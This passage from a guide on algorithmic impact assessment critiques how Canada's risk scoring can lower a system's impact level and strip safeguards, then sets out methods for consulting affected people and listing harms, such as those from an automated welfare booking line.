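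That last requirement is valuable because missing data are a common reason for skipping a comparison. But the draft only recommends the breakdown, and it requires no deeper analysis for a Level IV system, which could do irreversible harm, than for a Level II system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that a significant change to a system calls for a new impact assessment and may mean updating the GBA Plus.

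Anyone applying the directive should look up its requirements by name in the version in force, because the numbering keeps changing. The GBA Plus requirement was subsection 6.3.6 in 2023, 6.3.7 in the 2024 draft, and 6.3.8 on the Secretariat's May 2026 page.

### How the scoring can remove safeguards

The department adds up its points from the risk questions and divides the total by the maximum of 169. A result of up to 25% means Level I, 26% to 50% means Level II, 51% to 75% means Level III, and anything higher means Level IV.

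The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If the department earns at least 80% of these, it can deduct 15% from its risk score; otherwise it deducts nothing.

Suppose the welfare office were a federal department and its model scored 90 risk points. That is 53% of 169, which puts the model at Level III. If the office also earned 62 mitigation points, just over the 61.6 needed for a reduction, the risk score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and the model would move to Level II. The same reduction would lower the level of any model with a raw score between 87 and 99.

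Under the 2024 draft, the change would have these effects:

| Safeguard | Level III | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | A human must make it | The system may make it without direct human involvement |
| Approval before launch | The deputy head, the department's most senior official | An assistant deputy minister |
| Staff training | Recurring, with technical detail about the system | Basic training for each role |
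| Public notice | Plain-language notice that directs clients to a published explanation | Plain-language notice |
| Expert review | At least one qualified expert | The same |
| GBA Plus | Mandatory | Mandatory |

The 2023 text differs in some details, such as requiring no special approval at Level II, but it too does not require a human decision-maker at that level. This is a serious loss for a welfare applicant, because the directive would let software decide whether to stop the payment, a decision an official would have to make at Level III.

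For a fairness review, the drop from Level II to Level I matters even more. A system with a raw score between 44 and 49 starts at Level II, and the deduction takes it to Level I. The department then no longer has to do a GBA Plus, consult an expert reviewer or give an individual explanation to each person it refuses.

There is a case for the deduction because it rewards departments for reducing risk, and a system with good appeals and monitoring is probably safer than one without. But the 77 points cover many kinds of work, including audit trails, privacy, data security and bias. A department can therefore earn the deduction largely through good record-keeping, which does little to help someone the model wrongly picked out.

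Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 points. A project that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67 (87%), five more than it needs. Other parts of the directive would still require it to talk to its lawyers, but the scoring gives it no strong reason to talk to claimants. An organisation that copies the Canadian scheme could fix this by setting separate minimums for consultation and bias testing. It could also keep the requirements for a human decision-maker and a GBA Plus regardless of the mitigation score.

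At the design stage, many of the mitigation questions concern plans, such as whether the department will test for bias or consult clients. The department reports whether it has done these things only when it repeats the assessment before launch, so reviewers should treat an early score as provisional.

### When nobody knows the answer

The Secretariat tells departments to "select the lowest score option" when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no points for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it is incautious for risk questions, because a department that has not investigated a risk gets the same score as one that investigated and found none.

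Suppose the welfare office has 84 risk points, just under 50%, but doesn't know how long the effects of a wrong decision last, how serious they are for people's health, or whether they are reversible. It picks the lowest option for all three. If the correct answers would have added two points each, the true score is 90 and the model belongs at Level III.

The instruction is practical because departments know little early in a project, and scoring every unknown at the maximum could put a harmless filing tool at Level III or IV. They can correct their answers in the second assessment, but they may still lack the information by then, especially if a vendor withholds it. In the *Bridges* case on facial recognition, a British court found the police at fault for this kind of ignorance.

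A better rule is to make "unknown" a separate answer. The organisation can leave this answer unscored at the design stage, as long as it names someone to find out and sets a deadline. If the answer is still unknown just before launch, the organisation should score it as the highest risk. The 2025 questionnaire partly does this by offering "unsure" as an answer to the questions on representative data, bias and consultation.

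### An employment insurance system with no GBA Plus

One of the completed assessments published by the Canadian government shows how a form can exempt a department from looking for unequal effects. It concerns employment insurance, which pays people who have lost their jobs. Officials may have to recalculate a benefit when new information about the claim arrives. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports about 300,000 recalculations in a usual year, rising to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

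The department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the claims with no predicted change so that officers could concentrate on the rest. The department recognised that the main danger was that the model might put someone who is owed money in the "no change" group.

The department filled in an older version of the questionnaire. It answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, and that the system would create no barriers for disabled people and have little or no effect on rights, equality, health or economic interests. The system scored 30 points, which made it Level I, and the results page lists the GBA Plus requirement as "None". The department reported that it had not done a GBA Plus of the data and had consulted nobody outside the federal government.

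The questions about data contributed 18 of the 30 points. Using several data sources added four points and connecting to other IT systems added another four, while the rating for effects on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy added one. The department justified that rating and its rating for rights and freedoms with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, which does not mention any group of claimants.

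The department supported its rating for economic interests by writing that the model identifies "no change" claims accurately "at a rate of 90%". This could mean either that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, or that 90% of the claims it labels "no change" are labelled correctly. If the second meaning is right, 10,000 of every 100,000 claims closed this way would have changed after a recalculation, and some of the claimants would be owed money. The department gave no figures by group, so a reader cannot tell whether these errors fall more heavily on some groups, such as people with several short jobs.

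The department had safeguards. Officers checked a random selection of the "no change" claims by hand and would recalculate any claim a client asked about. The department also had a documented but unpublished process for testing its data for bias. The system may well have been low-risk, but recalculation on request mainly helps people who suspect a mistake and know how to complain. A GBA Plus could have examined who those people are.

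The scoring is circular because departments need the analysis to find out whether a system affects groups unequally, but their own early estimate of the effects helps decide whether they must do the analysis. The 2025 questions would have made the department explain more, but under the 2024 draft a Level I system would still not need GBA Plus. A one-page check at Level I, with error rates for a few large groups, would fill most of this gap with little extra work.

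### The CSIRO bank of 253 questions

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have gone much further than Canada. Their paper, *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity*, contains 253 questions arranged under the five pillars introduced earlier: humans, data, process, system and governance.

The researchers wrote 128 questions by hand from 46 guidelines on diversity and inclusion. They then gave each guideline to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked for up to five questions, which produced 230 more. Merging the two sets and removing overlaps left 264. Two of the researchers cut these to 223 by deleting duplicates and questions that asked for opinions, such as whether the respondent believed in an inclusive AI ecosystem. The researchers then added questions based on 79 challenges they had found in academic papers, and others from an earlier question bank on responsible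 AI, which drew on five frameworks, including Canada's questionnaire.

The deletions were sensible because reviewers cannot check what someone believes. The question bank is also broader than the Canadian form, since it covers who builds and governs a system as well as how it performs.

The evidence that it works is weak, however. The researchers tested it on 70 AI-generated personas representing people in various AI jobs and industries. The personas had no deadlines and didn't need to search for missing files or persuade vendors to release test results. None represented someone who had lost a benefit because of AI. The researchers also reviewed the machine-written questions themselves. Their review is a useful check on the wording, but it can't establish whether a busy project team would answer the questions honestly or find a problem by doing so.

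The bank is best used as a source of questions to select and adapt. The welfare office could read all 253 in an afternoon, pick the dozen that suit its model and rewrite them for its own staff.

### Length, evidence and scores

A longer form is less likely to leave out a harm but also less likely to get careful answers. The first version of Canada's questionnaire had about 57 questions, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* estimated that it took 35 minutes to complete. Nobody could test a system for bias in that time, so the estimate must be for a department that already has the answers. If each answer took ten minutes to research, the current 106 questions would take about 18 hours and the CSIRO question bank about 42.

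New Zealand avoids some of this work by dividing the assessment into stages. Its agencies start with a short form, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Threshold Assessment Questionnaire*, which records the author, the approver and whether the project needs a full assessment. According to data.govt.nz's *Algorithm impact assessment toolkit*, the agency then completes a longer questionnaire if the reviewer considers it necessary, and summarises the harms, risks and controls in a report template. This is probably the best arrangement for an organisation with many small systems. But the short form must include a real fairness question, or it will let through the same systems as Canada's Level I.

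Tick boxes are quick to fill in and let a central office compare many systems, but they often record that a process exists and leave out what it found. In the employment insurance assessment, the department earned two points for having a documented process to test its data for bias, and it would have earned the same two points if the tests had found a large gap. Canadian departments must be ready to supply documents on request, and under the 2024 draft the expert reviewers at Levels II to IV also examine the assessment and its supporting papers. Attaching the evidence from the start would be simpler and would let anyone who opens the form read the test results.

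Written reasons are not enough either, as the pasted paragraph about the backlog shows. The Secretariat has since written a guide to the questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes as a way to improve the consistency and quality of responses. A good prompt is difficult to answer with generic text. For example, "Name the group with the highest rate of wrong decisions and give the rate" is harder to answer with a paragraph about efficiency than "Explain the impact on equality" is.

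Scores are a reasonable way to decide how much scrutiny a system needs, because they are consistent and hard for a manager to dispute. But points for unrelated matters can outweigh a serious problem, so a total score is a poor test of fairness. Certain answers should therefore trigger a full review regardless of the total, such as an answer showing that a wrong decision could leave someone without income for a month.

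Researchers have also tried designing these forms with the people who use them. The CSIRO researchers describe an early project in which Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners over several rounds to design a fairness checklist and to understand how checklists can help put ethical principles into practice. Much of the later work produced longer lists, including a risk-assessment bank of 293 questions. A smaller study again involved users. Researchers showed art historians who were using an AI image search tool an existing bank of questions about explaining AI decisions, then added 11 questions and expanded the descriptions.

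An organisation can run a similar trial in a day by asking two people who know the same system to complete the draft form separately, then comparing their answers. If they disagree about a fact, the question probably needs rewriting. The organisation should also show the form to a claimants' adviser, who may notice a harm that none of the questions cover.

### A model set of questions

An organisation could add the following ten questions to a general risk form. They draw on the Canadian questionnaire but require evidence with every answer. Later sections explain how to consult people and run the tests.

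| Question | Evidence an adequate answer needs |
|---|---|
| What decision will the system influence, and what happens to someone it gets wrong? | Each step from the system's output to the outcome, with the money and time at stake, checked by a member of staff who handles cases |
| Which groups, including intersectional groups, might it affect differently? | Named groups with estimated numbers and sources, and a list of groups for which no data exist |
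| Whom do the data leave out or misrepresent? | A comparison of the training data with the people the system will judge, and an account of who chose and labelled the past cases |
| Which variables could be proxies? | Every variable, the result of checking it against protected characteristics, and a reason for keeping each suspected proxy |
| How do errors differ between groups? | Test results with the number of people in each group, the error measure, the date and the version of the system |
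| Can everyone complete every step? | Notes from trials with disabled people, people who need another language and people without internet access, including what failed |
| What did affected people say, and what changed? | Dates, participants and whom they spoke for, with a decision and a reason for each request |
| What would happen without this system? | Error rates, delays and costs for the current process and for at least one simpler alternative |
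| How can someone challenge a result and recover a loss? | The actual notice, the deadline, the responsible office and a trial run by someone outside the project |
| What is still unknown? | Each gap, the person who will close it, the deadline and the risk rating if it stays open |

A short answer can be adequate. On proxies, the welfare office could write: "We checked all 31 variables. Number of past addresses was strongly correlated with recent migration. Removing it lowered accuracy from 81% to 80%, so we removed it on 4 March. The results are attached." Writing only "We removed nationality from the data" would not be enough.

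## Choosing the reviewers and consulting the people affected

Nobody at the welfare office could answer all ten questions alone. An engineer knows which variables the model uses, and a caseworker knows what happens to an applicant with a high score. Only someone who has gone four weeks without income can describe what it is like. The office has to decide who will write the answers, who will check them, and whom to consult outside its staff.

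| Who | What they contribute | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | How the system works and which changes are feasible | Harms outside their own experience, and faults in a project they want to finish |
| Staff who will use the system | What happens between a score and a decision | Applicants who gave up before reaching them |
| Legal staff | Which duties apply and what records a court would expect | Harm that is lawful |
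| Equality specialists | Which groups to compare, and where discrimination has happened before | Technical faults, unless someone explains the model |
| Independent experts | A check by people with nothing to gain from the launch | Local practice, and anything missing from the documents they receive |
| People the system affects | What a mistake costs, and which steps they cannot complete | Differences in error rates that only a count would show |

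Many participants in the user study for *Farsight* (2024), a tool that prompts developers to think about harms, found it hard to see past their own experience, which is some evidence for the product team's blind spot. Specialists did not fully solve this problem, because those who rated the harms for the study often disagreed with one another.

CSIRO (2023) advises project owners to involve people who have relevant knowledge but will never use the system. For the welfare office, this could be a debt adviser who knows which applicants fall behind on rent first. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024) distinguishes domain experts from "experiential experts", but leaves open how many of each a review needs and how to settle their disagreements. A reasonable rule is to record both views and require the decision-maker to explain the choice between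 them.

### Self-assessment, a separate team or an outside reviewer

Self-assessment takes the fewest resources, and it puts the questions to the people who can still change the design. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) starts with such an exercise. The project team meets for two or three hours to discuss its system's best and worst outcomes and who could be harmed, and a notetaker spends another hour or two writing up the answers. But a team that wants to launch has a reason to rate its own risks as low. Canada's employment insurance assessment was a self-assessment, and it used the same paragraph about the backlog to justify two different ratings.

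A separate internal team, such as an equality or audit unit, has less at stake in any one project than the project team does. It can usually see confidential data and vendor contracts without a new agreement, and its staff learn to recognise weak answers as they do more reviews. But they still work for the same director as the project team, and may hesitate to delay a project the director has announced.

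Outside reviewers can be blunter, and the public has more reason to believe them. They are also slower and cost more, and they depend on the organisation for documents. If the organisation chooses and pays them, they may want to be hired again. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered using an independent assessor for the NHS. *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) describes this as a short-term solution while there is little agreement on what makes an assessment adequate.

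These options work best together. The product team should draft every assessment, because nobody else knows the system well enough, and an internal team should check the draft. Outside review is worth the extra time and money only for high-stakes systems, such as the welfare model.

### What an outside reviewer examines in Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) sets out how to conduct the expert review that Canada requires at Level II and above, and who can do it.

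A reviewer needs at least five years of relevant work experience, although a department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. The experience can be technical, such as data science, or in a field such as ethics, privacy, public policy, or diversity and inclusion. Someone who can't program could therefore qualify. The reviewer may come from government, a university, a civil society organisation or a private company, and must be able to get the right security clearance.

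Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, including any part in designing the system, personal or professional ties to the department, and payment for the review. The Secretariat allows payment but wants it documented and, where possible, made to the reviewer's institution. This is a sensible compromise, since few qualified people will work unpaid for months. The Secretariat also warns departments about reviewing each other's systems, because each would have a reason to be lenient.

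The reviewer starts by checking the department's questionnaire answers against the evidence to confirm the impact level. If the answers look wrong, the reviewer should not continue until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. This check helps guard against the scoring problems described earlier, but it can't catch a system wrongly scored at Level I, because systems at that level don't get a reviewer.

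The reviewer then examines the data, the model, privacy, security and the department's plans for managing risk. For fairness, the department should supply its bias tests of the data and the model, its GBA Plus, a summary of what the people it consulted said, and an explanation of how clients can challenge a decision. The reviewer should have access to the model where possible but does not have to reproduce the department's results. A reviewer who only reads the test report could notice that it leaves out recent migrants, but would probably miss a programming error that put half of them in the wrong group.

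The Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months for the review. It should happen late enough for the reviewer to judge the actual system and early enough for the department to fix it. Systems at Levels II and III need one report, and those at Level IV need at least two independent ones. Each report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones.

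The project lead drafts a response to the report, and the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme considers both before launch. The reviewer cannot block the launch. The department must publish the report or a plain-language summary. The Secretariat encourages departments to publish their responses but does not require it, so the public may learn that a reviewer found a major issue without learning what the department did about it.

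The guide also recommends including people from affected groups where possible. One such person on an expert panel is a poor substitute for a consultation, where people can talk among themselves and raise subjects the experts have not thought of.

### A community consultation, step by step

In May 2026 the research institute Data & Society and the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, published free materials for running such a consultation. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* is mainly for city staff without a large technical team. Data & Society developed the methods over 18 months of pilots.

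**Choosing partner groups.** Staff first list local organisations to approach. Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan*, part of the toolkit, directs them to groups that serve vulnerable people and to workers whose jobs the system will change. The reasoning is that designing for the people most at risk tends to help others too, as dropped kerbs for wheelchair users also help people with pushchairs. The welfare office might approach a lone parents' charity, a migrant advice centre, an association of blind people and the caseworkers' union. Many applicants belong to no organisation, so the office should also invite some people directly, perhaps from its own waiting room.

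Each group starts with a 90-minute interactive lecture on AI, which the partner organisation can co-host. The lecture gives participants enough shared background to question the system later. The welfare office could also show how changing two answers on a fictional application would move it up the list. Participants also receive a consent form.

Staff open the session by presenting the system for at least ten minutes, then lead an hour of discussion. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab divides that hour into 10 minutes for first reactions and questions, 15 for hopes, 15 for concerns, 15 for expectations and 5 to close. The prompts on expectations cover how the agency will use the data, who can see it, how long the agency will keep it, and what protections people in the community will have.

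These prompts would suit a camera system better than a welfare model. The office should add its own: "What would you do if your payment stopped for four weeks?", "Could you upload these documents within ten days?", and "Should we be doing this at all, and what would you try instead?" Staff can repeat the session as the project changes.

The toolkit includes a template for drawing findings from the sessions. The welfare office could give each concern a row listing the groups that raised it, the evidence that would confirm it, and the person who must reply. It should keep concerns that only one person raised, since a blind applicant may be the only person in the room who knows that the website doesn't work with a screen reader.

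Staff complete a short or full report template. Data & Society recommends posting the report publicly and sharing it with the communities that took part.

For each group, the agency should plan two 90-minute sessions in an accessible public room with a screen, and bring trained interpreters. It should offer childcare and snacks, give participants gift cards and pay the partner organisations a fee. Afterwards, participants need a contact for questions, which can be an online form if someone monitors it. Slides, scripts and consent forms are available in Spanish. A welfare office also needs to check whether a gift card would count as income and reduce a claimant's benefit.

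Data & Society recommends starting to consult residents while the project is still an idea. The next good opportunity is when the agency asks vendors for information, because it can turn residents' concerns into questions for the vendors. The materials also cover pilots, launches and public crises, but less can be changed by then.

Data & Society acknowledges that the process "does not quantify the changes introduced by a system". If 3 of 12 participants believe the office checks migrants more often, it would be wrong to report that 25% of claimants have been treated unfairly, but their belief is a reason to compare how often the office checks migrants and other claimants. Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) explains why the researchers now think of the work as "impact engagement" rather than "assessment".

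The evidence that the method works comes from the institute's own pilots. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* describes the first three, which involved city government in San José, support for victims of gender-based violence in South Africa, and a commercial wellness product in San Francisco. It reports that participants identified concrete risks and did not need technical expertise to challenge a system. These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who designed the method and do not establish how many harms the participants missed.

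### The Ada Lovelace Institute's design for the NHS

An organisation that reviews many systems could keep a standing panel instead of recruiting people for each one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed such a panel with the NHS AI Lab for the proposed National Medical Imaging Platform, a database of medical scans. Companies and researchers who wanted to use the scans to build or test AI would first have to complete an impact assessment.

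After the project team's own exercise, a data access committee would filter out incomplete applications. The remaining applicants would each attend a three-hour workshop with 8 to 12 people from a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public. The panel would reflect the range of people the systems might affect, including by ethnic background, health condition and access to care. Its members would have a two-hour induction beforehand.

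At the workshop, the developers would explain their system in plain English for 20 minutes and take questions for another 20. The panellists would then spend 45 to 60 minutes listing possible effects, and another 25 grouping them and voting on which mattered most. The developers would watch this part in silence unless the facilitator needed a fact from them. An independent specialist would help the panellists with technical points.

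The design has a good safeguard against developers who play down what they hear. A rapporteur from the NHS writes a separate account of the workshop, which the panellists check. The developers revise their assessment, and the panellists have two to four weeks to comment on the proposed fixes. The panellists can also say whether they think the system should be permitted. The committee then compares the developers' version with the rapporteur's. If the two differ significantly, it can require the developers to do more work or refuse them the data. At least two of the committee's 11 or more members would represent patients.

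In an earlier draft, applicants ran their own workshops. The institute dropped this idea after small companies said in interviews that they had too little money and struggled to recruit. It also worried about "participation washing", in which an organisation reports participants' views in a way that hides their concerns.

The institute estimated these costs for a panel of 30 people and a batch of five projects:

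| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, at £100 a person | £3,000 |
| Administration | £2,000–£4,000 |
| Pay, at £20–£30 an hour for 23 hours each | £13,800–£20,700 |
| Total | £18,800–£27,700 |

This comes to between £3,760 and £5,540 per project, excluding staff time, venues and accessibility support. The pay estimate is probably too high, because it is based on all 30 panellists attending all five workshops, while the design allows at most 12 at each.

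The institute based the design on existing research, 20 expert interviews and NHS documents, and had not tried the design when it published the report in February 2022. The NHS AI Lab committed to a trial. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a web page last edited in February 2026, lists the wider programme as completed but still describes the trial as under way. It links to the original report, user guide and template but gives no results. Other organisations can reuse the agenda and budget, but this project provides no evidence that the workshops changed a system or prevented a harm. The institute warned that the workshops were not guaranteed to change a design.

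### Whether different people find different harms

Many organisations assume that a more diverse team will produce a fairer system. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this idea in a field experiment with about 400 AI engineers. Each engineer built an algorithm to predict people's maths performance, and the researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of bias and technical knowledge of AI ethics. They then analysed 8.2 million predictions.

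In an experiment on building models, biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased algorithms. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy. A mixed team may therefore be useful because its members make different mistakes, even if none of them is less biased. People may behave differently when they review a model than when they build one.

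The research on direct experience is more favourable, though less rigorous. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares Reddit users' accounts of AI harms with lists written by experts. MIT's AI Risk Repository treats privacy as one category, but the users described four distinct kinds of privacy harm. Some users grieved when a company discontinued their AI companion, a harm with no direct equivalent in any of the expert lists. The users seldom mentioned environmental damage or concentrated power, which are hard to trace to a particular product. Reddit users also don't represent the public well, especially people without internet access.

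A related limit appears in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026). Earlier work had found that users can identify harms specific to their communities that researchers and practitioners overlooked. But user-centered audits mostly pick up harms that people notice and feel bad about. Users would probably miss a difference in error rates, just as the claimants on the welfare office's board would.

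The harms people expect from biased AI also depend on the setting. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, gave participants short hypothetical cases of biased AI in disease diagnosis and hiring, and asked which harms might follow. The answers varied between the two fields and with the role of the person in the case. A list of harms from a hiring project is therefore a weak starting point for a hospital. However, the answers only show which harms participants found plausible, so they cannot establish which would occur.

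None of these studies gave the same system to different kinds of reviewers and then compared their predictions with what happened after launch. They do support asking people with direct experience about everyday harms, and measuring error rates no matter how diverse the team is. They give little reason to expect that changing who builds a model will remove bias that comes from the data.

### When consultation is only for show

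Critics object that consultation can lend legitimacy to a decision that an organisation has already made. Suppose the welfare office signs its contract in March and invites claimants to a workshop in May. They object to the model, the office thanks them, and the launch goes ahead in June. The claimants would have done better to write to a newspaper, because the office can now say that it "consulted affected communities", and a councillor who reads this may assume that they agreed.

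San José had a milder version of this problem. The city was running a computer vision pilot, and its digital privacy office was already working with Data & Society to consult local organisations. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* reports that residents, many of them working for immigrant rights, had raised concerns, and that the city had contacted organisations representing homeless people. The Guardian then reported on the pilot as automated surveillance of homelessness, and a fierce public backlash followed. The consultation was genuine, but meeting a few organisations did not inform the wider public. With a short public notice before the pilot, people could at least have heard about it from the city first.

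The Ada Lovelace Institute's suggestion that some participation is better than none holds only if the organisation still has something to decide. Otherwise, participants give up their time and the organisation can cite the consultation to defend decisions it had already made. Consultation can influence an organisation's decisions when it meets three conditions. Support for these conditions comes mostly from reasoning, because the work described above did not compare consultations that met them with consultations that did not.

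Consulting people early makes it easier to act on what they say. If claimants explain before the tender that many of them cannot upload documents, the office can require the vendor to support paper forms in the specification. If they raise this after launch, the office would have to renegotiate the contract.

Participants should also get a written response to each concern they raise. Canada's guide tells departments to consider publishing what they will change after a peer review and why they reject any recommendation, and claimants deserve at least as much. Each response should state what will change and when, or why nothing will, as in "We will keep paying applicants during a check, starting on 1 June" or "We will not do this, because it would cost £400,000 a year". A reply such as "We have noted your concerns about delays" is not enough. Participants should approve the record of what they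 said before anyone replies to it.

The last condition is that someone has the power to change or halt the project because of what people said. The NHS design gives this power to the committee that controls the data. The Canadian peer reviewer and the participants in the Data & Society process lack it. Without it, an organisation can hear a clear objection and carry on, as Amsterdam did when it piloted its welfare model despite opposition from the city's council of welfare recipients.

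A fair argument against giving a panel an outright veto is that nobody elected its 12 members, and they could block a system that would get thousands of people paid faster. A compromise is to let the panel force a public decision by a body that does not run the project, such as a city council committee, and to suspend the launch until that body has voted. An office that won't accept even this should say in the invitation which decisions are still open, so people can decide whether to come.

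## Listing who could be harmed or shut out

A claimant at a consultation session might say, "Those phone robots never understand me." This could be a serious problem, but reviewers can't test it until they know where the call fails, for whom, why, and what the caller loses.

Suppose the welfare office wants to replace its receptionists with an automated line for booking interviews. Applicants who miss the ten-day deadline for an interview lose their claim and have to start again, which takes about four weeks. The vendor describes the product like this: "The line recognises the caller's speech, confirms their identity, offers a time and sends a text message." The vendor mentions no harm and only one kind of person, the caller. Reviewers can turn this description into a list of testable harms in five steps.

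### From a description to a list

The reviewers first list every point at which the system affects someone, from hearing about it to sorting out a mistake. For the phone line, these points are the letter with the number on it, the greeting, the identity check, the conversation, the text message, and what happens after a wrong booking. A receptionist can describe most of these from memory, but the reviewers should also ring a test version of the line themselves.

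They then name the groups at each point. Zowghi and da Rimini's list of attributes is a good prompt because it includes some that reviewers easily forget, such as criminal record, immigrant status and neurodiversity. Reviewers should add circumstances that the law may not protect, such as having no phone credit or living in a shared room. They should also include people who never use the system. Tantalaki and colleagues use the term "passive stakeholders" for people whom a system may affect substantially but who have no part in building or running it. For example, if the line fails a parent, the children lose income too.

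The third step is to write each harm and its cause in one sentence. For example, "The line treats a long pause as the end of an answer, so it cuts off people who stammer" gives an engineer a setting to look for and a tester something to try. Tantalaki and colleagues borrow a list of five types of harm that can jog the memory:

- losing money, a service or an opportunity
- getting worse service, or having to work harder for the same service
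- losing privacy, control or wellbeing, or suffering damage to a relationship
- being stereotyped, demeaned or ignored as a group
- wider damage to society, such as deeper inequality

Some reviewers draw a grid with affected people in the rows and possible causes in the columns, then fill in the harms. The causes they list are biases, such as training data that leave people out, a poor stand-in for what the system should measure, or use in a setting the designers did not plan for. When a cell is empty, the reviewers ask whether they have missed something. These columns leave out causes outside the model, such as a closed reception desk, so reviewers should add columns for office rules, staffing and the design of letters and websites.

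Next, the reviewers rate how severe each harm is and whether anyone can undo it. In the table below, "high" means a threat to someone's income, home, health or safety, and "medium" means a loss of time, money or dignity. The rating should describe the harm to the person who would suffer most, because an average caller may have savings to fall back on. It should also leave out the number of people affected. If the office scored a two-minute delay as 1 and a lost income as 4, then multiplied by the number of people, a delay for 20,000 callers would score 20,000 and five lost incomes would score 20.

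Finally, each entry needs a check and a result that counts as failure. The easiest check is often to read a script or a setting. Other checks require a trial with people from the group, or a comparison of error rates across enough people to be reliable.

| Point | Who | Harm and cause | Severity; can anyone undo it? | Check, and what counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | People with no working phone | The letter offers no other way to book, so they miss the deadline | High; back pay won't undo an eviction | Try to book without a phone; failure if it is impossible |
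| Greeting | Deaf people and people who don't speak | The line accepts only speech, so they cannot start | High; partly | Paid testers try every other route; failure if any tester cannot book |
| Greeting | People who speak a language the line lacks | They guess at the questions and book the wrong interview, or hang up | High; partly | Compare the line's languages with those in case files; failure if a language has no interpreter |
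| Identity check | People who have changed their name | The line demands an exact match with an old file and rejects them | Medium if staff can correct it that day, otherwise high; yes, if quick | Make test calls with changed names; failure if a call ends without help |
| Identity check | People hiding from a violent partner in shared housing | They must say their name and date of birth aloud, and someone overhears | High; no | Read the script; failure if callers cannot use the keypad |
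| Conversation | People who stammer or answer slowly | The line treats a pause as the end of an answer and cuts them off | High; partly | Testers who stammer each make several calls; failure if the line cuts anyone off |
| Conversation | People with accents that are rare in the training recordings | The line mishears dates, so they miss the interview | High; partly | Compare booking errors by accent; failure if the gap exceeds a limit set beforehand |
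| Conversation | People with foreign accents | The line assumes they speak poor English and switches language unasked | Medium; partly | Testers from those groups review recorded calls; failure if it switches unasked |
| Text message | People who use a landline | They get no written reminder and forget the time | High; partly | Book from a landline; failure if no letter follows |

The office can fix several of these problems before it runs a statistical test. Letting callers use the keypad protects people in shared housing, and adding a postal reply slip to the letter helps people without phones.

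### Harms that a comparison of error rates misses

A standard comparison of errors by ethnic group would probably find only the misheard dates among the nine entries. Callers who cannot start are missing from the error rates, as are the people who gave up on the office's online form.

Suppose the office invites 1,000 applicants to book an interview, 50 of whom have a hearing or speech disability. Of those 50, 20 call and 19 succeed. Of the other 950, 900 call and 855 succeed. Only 38% of the disabled group get an interview, compared with 90% of the larger group. The call log doesn't show this gap, because 95% of callers in both groups succeed. Reviewers can find it by starting from the list of invitations instead, and then contacting some of the people who never booked.

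Languages can disappear from the figures in the same way. If the line works only in English and Spanish, it has no error rate for Somali because no call in Somali gets far enough to count. Without a model or test data, the office can check its case files for the languages its applicants speak and count how many applicants have no phone number on file, or no photo ID if the line requires one.

Stereotyping needs a different kind of check, because a system can give someone the right appointment in an insulting way. A tool that drafts letters might use a suspicious tone with people who have foreign names. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems based on language models. The practitioners often could not use the public tests for stereotyping and similar harms,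 either because the tests did not measure what they needed to know or because of practical or institutional obstacles. A small office can run a simpler check by generating pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's name and asking people from the groups concerned to read them side by side.

Reviewers can easily miss the loss of a human alternative because the vendor's description covers only what the new system does. A receptionist replaced by an automated phone line may also have calmed frightened callers, noticed that someone had no food, or told a caseworker that an applicant couldn't read. Reviewers should list these unofficial tasks before the office abolishes the post. If the office keeps a human option, reviewers should check that it is as quick as the automated line.

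### Why averages fail disabled people

An office may record a blind applicant and an applicant who stammers under the same heading, "disabled", although they need different things from a phone line. Suppose it recruits 40 disabled people to test its booking line: ten who are blind, ten who use wheelchairs, ten who wear hearing aids and ten who stammer. Everyone in the first three groups manages to book, but only two of those who stammer do. The overall success rate of 80% suggests a moderate problem for disabled people in general and hides the fact that all the failures were among people who stammer.

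Splitting the results by type of disability helps, but the groups soon become very small. People who stammer differ from one another, some conditions come and go, and many people have more than one disability. If 20 of the office's 20,000 yearly applicants speak through a speech synthesiser, a random test sample of 1,000 would contain one of them on average. Many people also don't tell a welfare office about a disability, so its records undercount disabled people.

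For small groups, a failed trial with a known cause is enough reason to act, even though a failure rate based on one caller is nearly worthless as a statistic. If the phone line hangs up on someone because it mistakes the caller's synthesised speech for a recorded advert, the reviewers have found a fault that will affect other people with similar devices. They can confirm it with a second call and ask the vendor to fix it.

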